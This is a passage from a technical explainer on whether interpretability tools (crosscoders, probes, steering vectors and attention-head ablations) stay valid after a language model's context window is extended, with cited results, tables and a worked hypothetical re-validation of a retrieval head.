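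This is a modest decline over an eightfold increase in length. But Llama 3.1 already had a 128,000-token window, so the test does not compare an extended model with its original, and it covers only about 6 per cent of that window. An autoencoder can also reconstruct a hidden state well even if a particular feature now responds to different text. Nobody appears to have tested whether features found in an original model keep their meaning after extension.

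Crosscoders could help with such a test. A crosscoder learns one set of features for two models, gives each feature a separate direction in each model, and can show which features the models share. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) applies crosscoders to models before and after chat training. Researchers could use the same method to compare an original and an extended model on the same short texts, then check whether the shared features still respond to the same content in longer ones.

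### Probes and steering vectors

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, for example to detect a harmful request. Probes trained on short inputs can work on long ones if their design suits the longer input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compares probes for Google's Gemini models on contexts of up to a million tokens. The best design trained only on short inputs had a test error of 2.53 per cent, compared with 2.38 per cent for a probe trained on long inputs, which cost 22 times as much to train.

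These probes were applied to the same model at both lengths, so their success does not show that a probe trained on the original model would work on the extended one. Extension changes the hidden states even on identical short text, and a small shift along the direction a probe uses could affect it more than a large shift in other directions. A developer can test this with little compute by applying the old probe, without retraining it, to both models' hidden states on the same labelled texts.

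A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal vectors to change its behaviour. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) computed one by averaging the difference between Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's query vectors with and without an instruction to put the answer in quotation marks. They added it to the model's query vectors on a task that required retrieving planted information. They also tested SKOP, a version that removes the parts of the steering vector most likely to draw attention away from important tokens.

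| Input length | Quotation marks, plain steering | Correct retrieval, plain steering | Quotation marks, SKOP | Correct retrieval, SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88.5% | 99.5% | 84.6% | 99.8% |
| 4,000 | 65.5% | 89.1% | 79.8% | 95.0% |
| 16,000 | 36.4% | 72.6% | 71.6% | 88.2% |

Without steering, retrieval was still 97.8 per cent accurate at 16,000 tokens. Plain steering therefore became less effective and more harmful as the input grew. Adding a vector $\lambda r$ to a query changes the logit of token $j$ by $\lambda r^\top k_j/\sqrt{d}$, and attention shifts if this change differs between tokens.

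Attention dilution may explain why steering does more harm in longer contexts. Suppose the relevant token has a logit lead of 12 and steering cuts it to 11. Among 1,024 tokens, the relevant token's share of attention falls from 99.4 to 98.3 per cent. Among 16,384, it falls from 91 to 79 per cent. The larger drop would help explain the loss of retrieval, but not necessarily the missing quotation marks.

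Luo and colleagues tested long inputs with one model and one steering task. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports that steering four models changed their accuracy on LongBench v2 by at most 6.1 points, with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. The paper suggests that the steering directions may apply less well to long text, but the benchmark measures a side effect of steering, so a small change could also mean that steering worked without harming the models' reasoning.

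Steering can also remain effective over a long answer if it is repeated. In *VERS* (2026), adding a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer removed 99 to 100 per cent of detected expressions of doubt, with no decline up to the fiftieth paragraph. These results may differ from Luo and colleagues' because the steering methods and behaviours were different, or because the answer was lengthened instead of the input.

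No published test appears to apply a steering vector from an original model to its extended version. If the vector acts on queries before rotation, changing RoPE can alter its effect even with fixed weights. This is because the vector adds $\lambda r^\top R_D k_j/\sqrt{d}$ to the attention logit, and $R_D$ depends on the rotation speeds.

### How to re-validate a head

A researcher can check a head from the original model in four steps:

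1. **Compare both models on the same short inputs.** The inputs should fit the original window and call for the head's role, for example by including planted sentences for a retrieval head. Running the original weights with the new RoPE settings as well separates the effect of the encoding from that of training.
2. **Measure the same score at rising lengths in the extended model.** The researcher should record the attention weight on the relevant token as well as whether it is the most attended token. Adding text without moving the relevant token further from the question helps separate dilution from the effects of distance.
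3. **Ablate the head at each length.** The researcher should compare the damage with that from matched random heads, using inputs that played no part in selecting the head.
4. **Apply a second detector.** If the first measures where the head reads, the second should measure what it writes.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows how the third step can go wrong. The output matrix mixes the results of all the heads in a layer, so code that zeroes part of the layer's final output removes parts of many heads' results at once. In GPT-2 small, the effects measured this way correlated at only 0.057 with those from zeroing each head's output before the mixing, and the two methods had none of their top five heads in common.

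Huang also recommends measuring the log-probability of the correct answer, because accuracy can miss a loss of confidence. In GPT-2 small, accuracy was 99.5 per cent on a copying task and zero on arithmetic, where it could not fall. On new copying examples, ablating one of the five selected heads reduced the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. But the evidence that these heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weaker in a larger run, so researchers should also test an unrelated task.

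For a group of heads, *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) gives a suitable formula. It compares related models before and after they learn to process another kind of input, such as images, but the method also applies to context extension. Let $t$ be the task score after ablating the group, and $\bar r$ the average score after ablating equally many random heads in each layer, drawn from outside the retrieval heads. The group's additional effect is

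$$E = \bar r - t$$

It is best to recalculate $\bar r$ at every length, since the model may become more sensitive to any ablation on long inputs.

In a hypothetical example, a developer extends a model's window from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens. Both before and after long-context training, one retrieval head gives the relevant token an attention logit 9 above every other token's. If the head gave all of its attention to the relevant token, it would add 3 to the correct answer's output logit. Without this head, the correct answer and one rival would be equally likely, and the other tokens the head reads favour neither answer.

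| Model and input length | Retrieval score | Attention on the relevant token | Added to the answer's logit | Fall in log-probability after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 4,096 | 0.60 | 66% | 1.99 | 0.57 |
| Extended, 4,096 | 0.60 | 66% | 1.99 | 0.57 |
| Extended, 32,768 | 0.60 | 20% | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Extended, 131,072 | 0.60 | 5.8% | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The head passes the first step, since the two models match on short inputs. Its retrieval score also stays the same at every length, because it still attends most to the relevant token. With the head intact, the model ranks the right answer first at every length, so accuracy would not reveal a problem.

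Suppose ablating other heads in the same layer reduces the log-probability by 0.03 on average, and by less than 0.10 in 95 per cent of cases. At 32,768 tokens, the retrieval head still has a clear effect, though less than half as large as before. At 131,072 tokens, its effect is within the range of the other heads' effects. The researcher can keep the description of where the head reads, but should not claim that the model depends on the head at the full length.

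The second detector helps explain the loss. If other heads had taken over the retrieval, ablating this head might have little effect even though it still added 1.99 to the answer's logit. But its contribution has fallen to 0.17, which suggests dilution. To test this, the researcher can raise the relevant token's attention logit in this head by $\ln(131{,}071/4{,}095)$, or about 3.47, at the longest length. This restores the token's share of attention to 66 per cent. If dilution is the cause, ablating the head should again reduce the log-probability by about 0.57.
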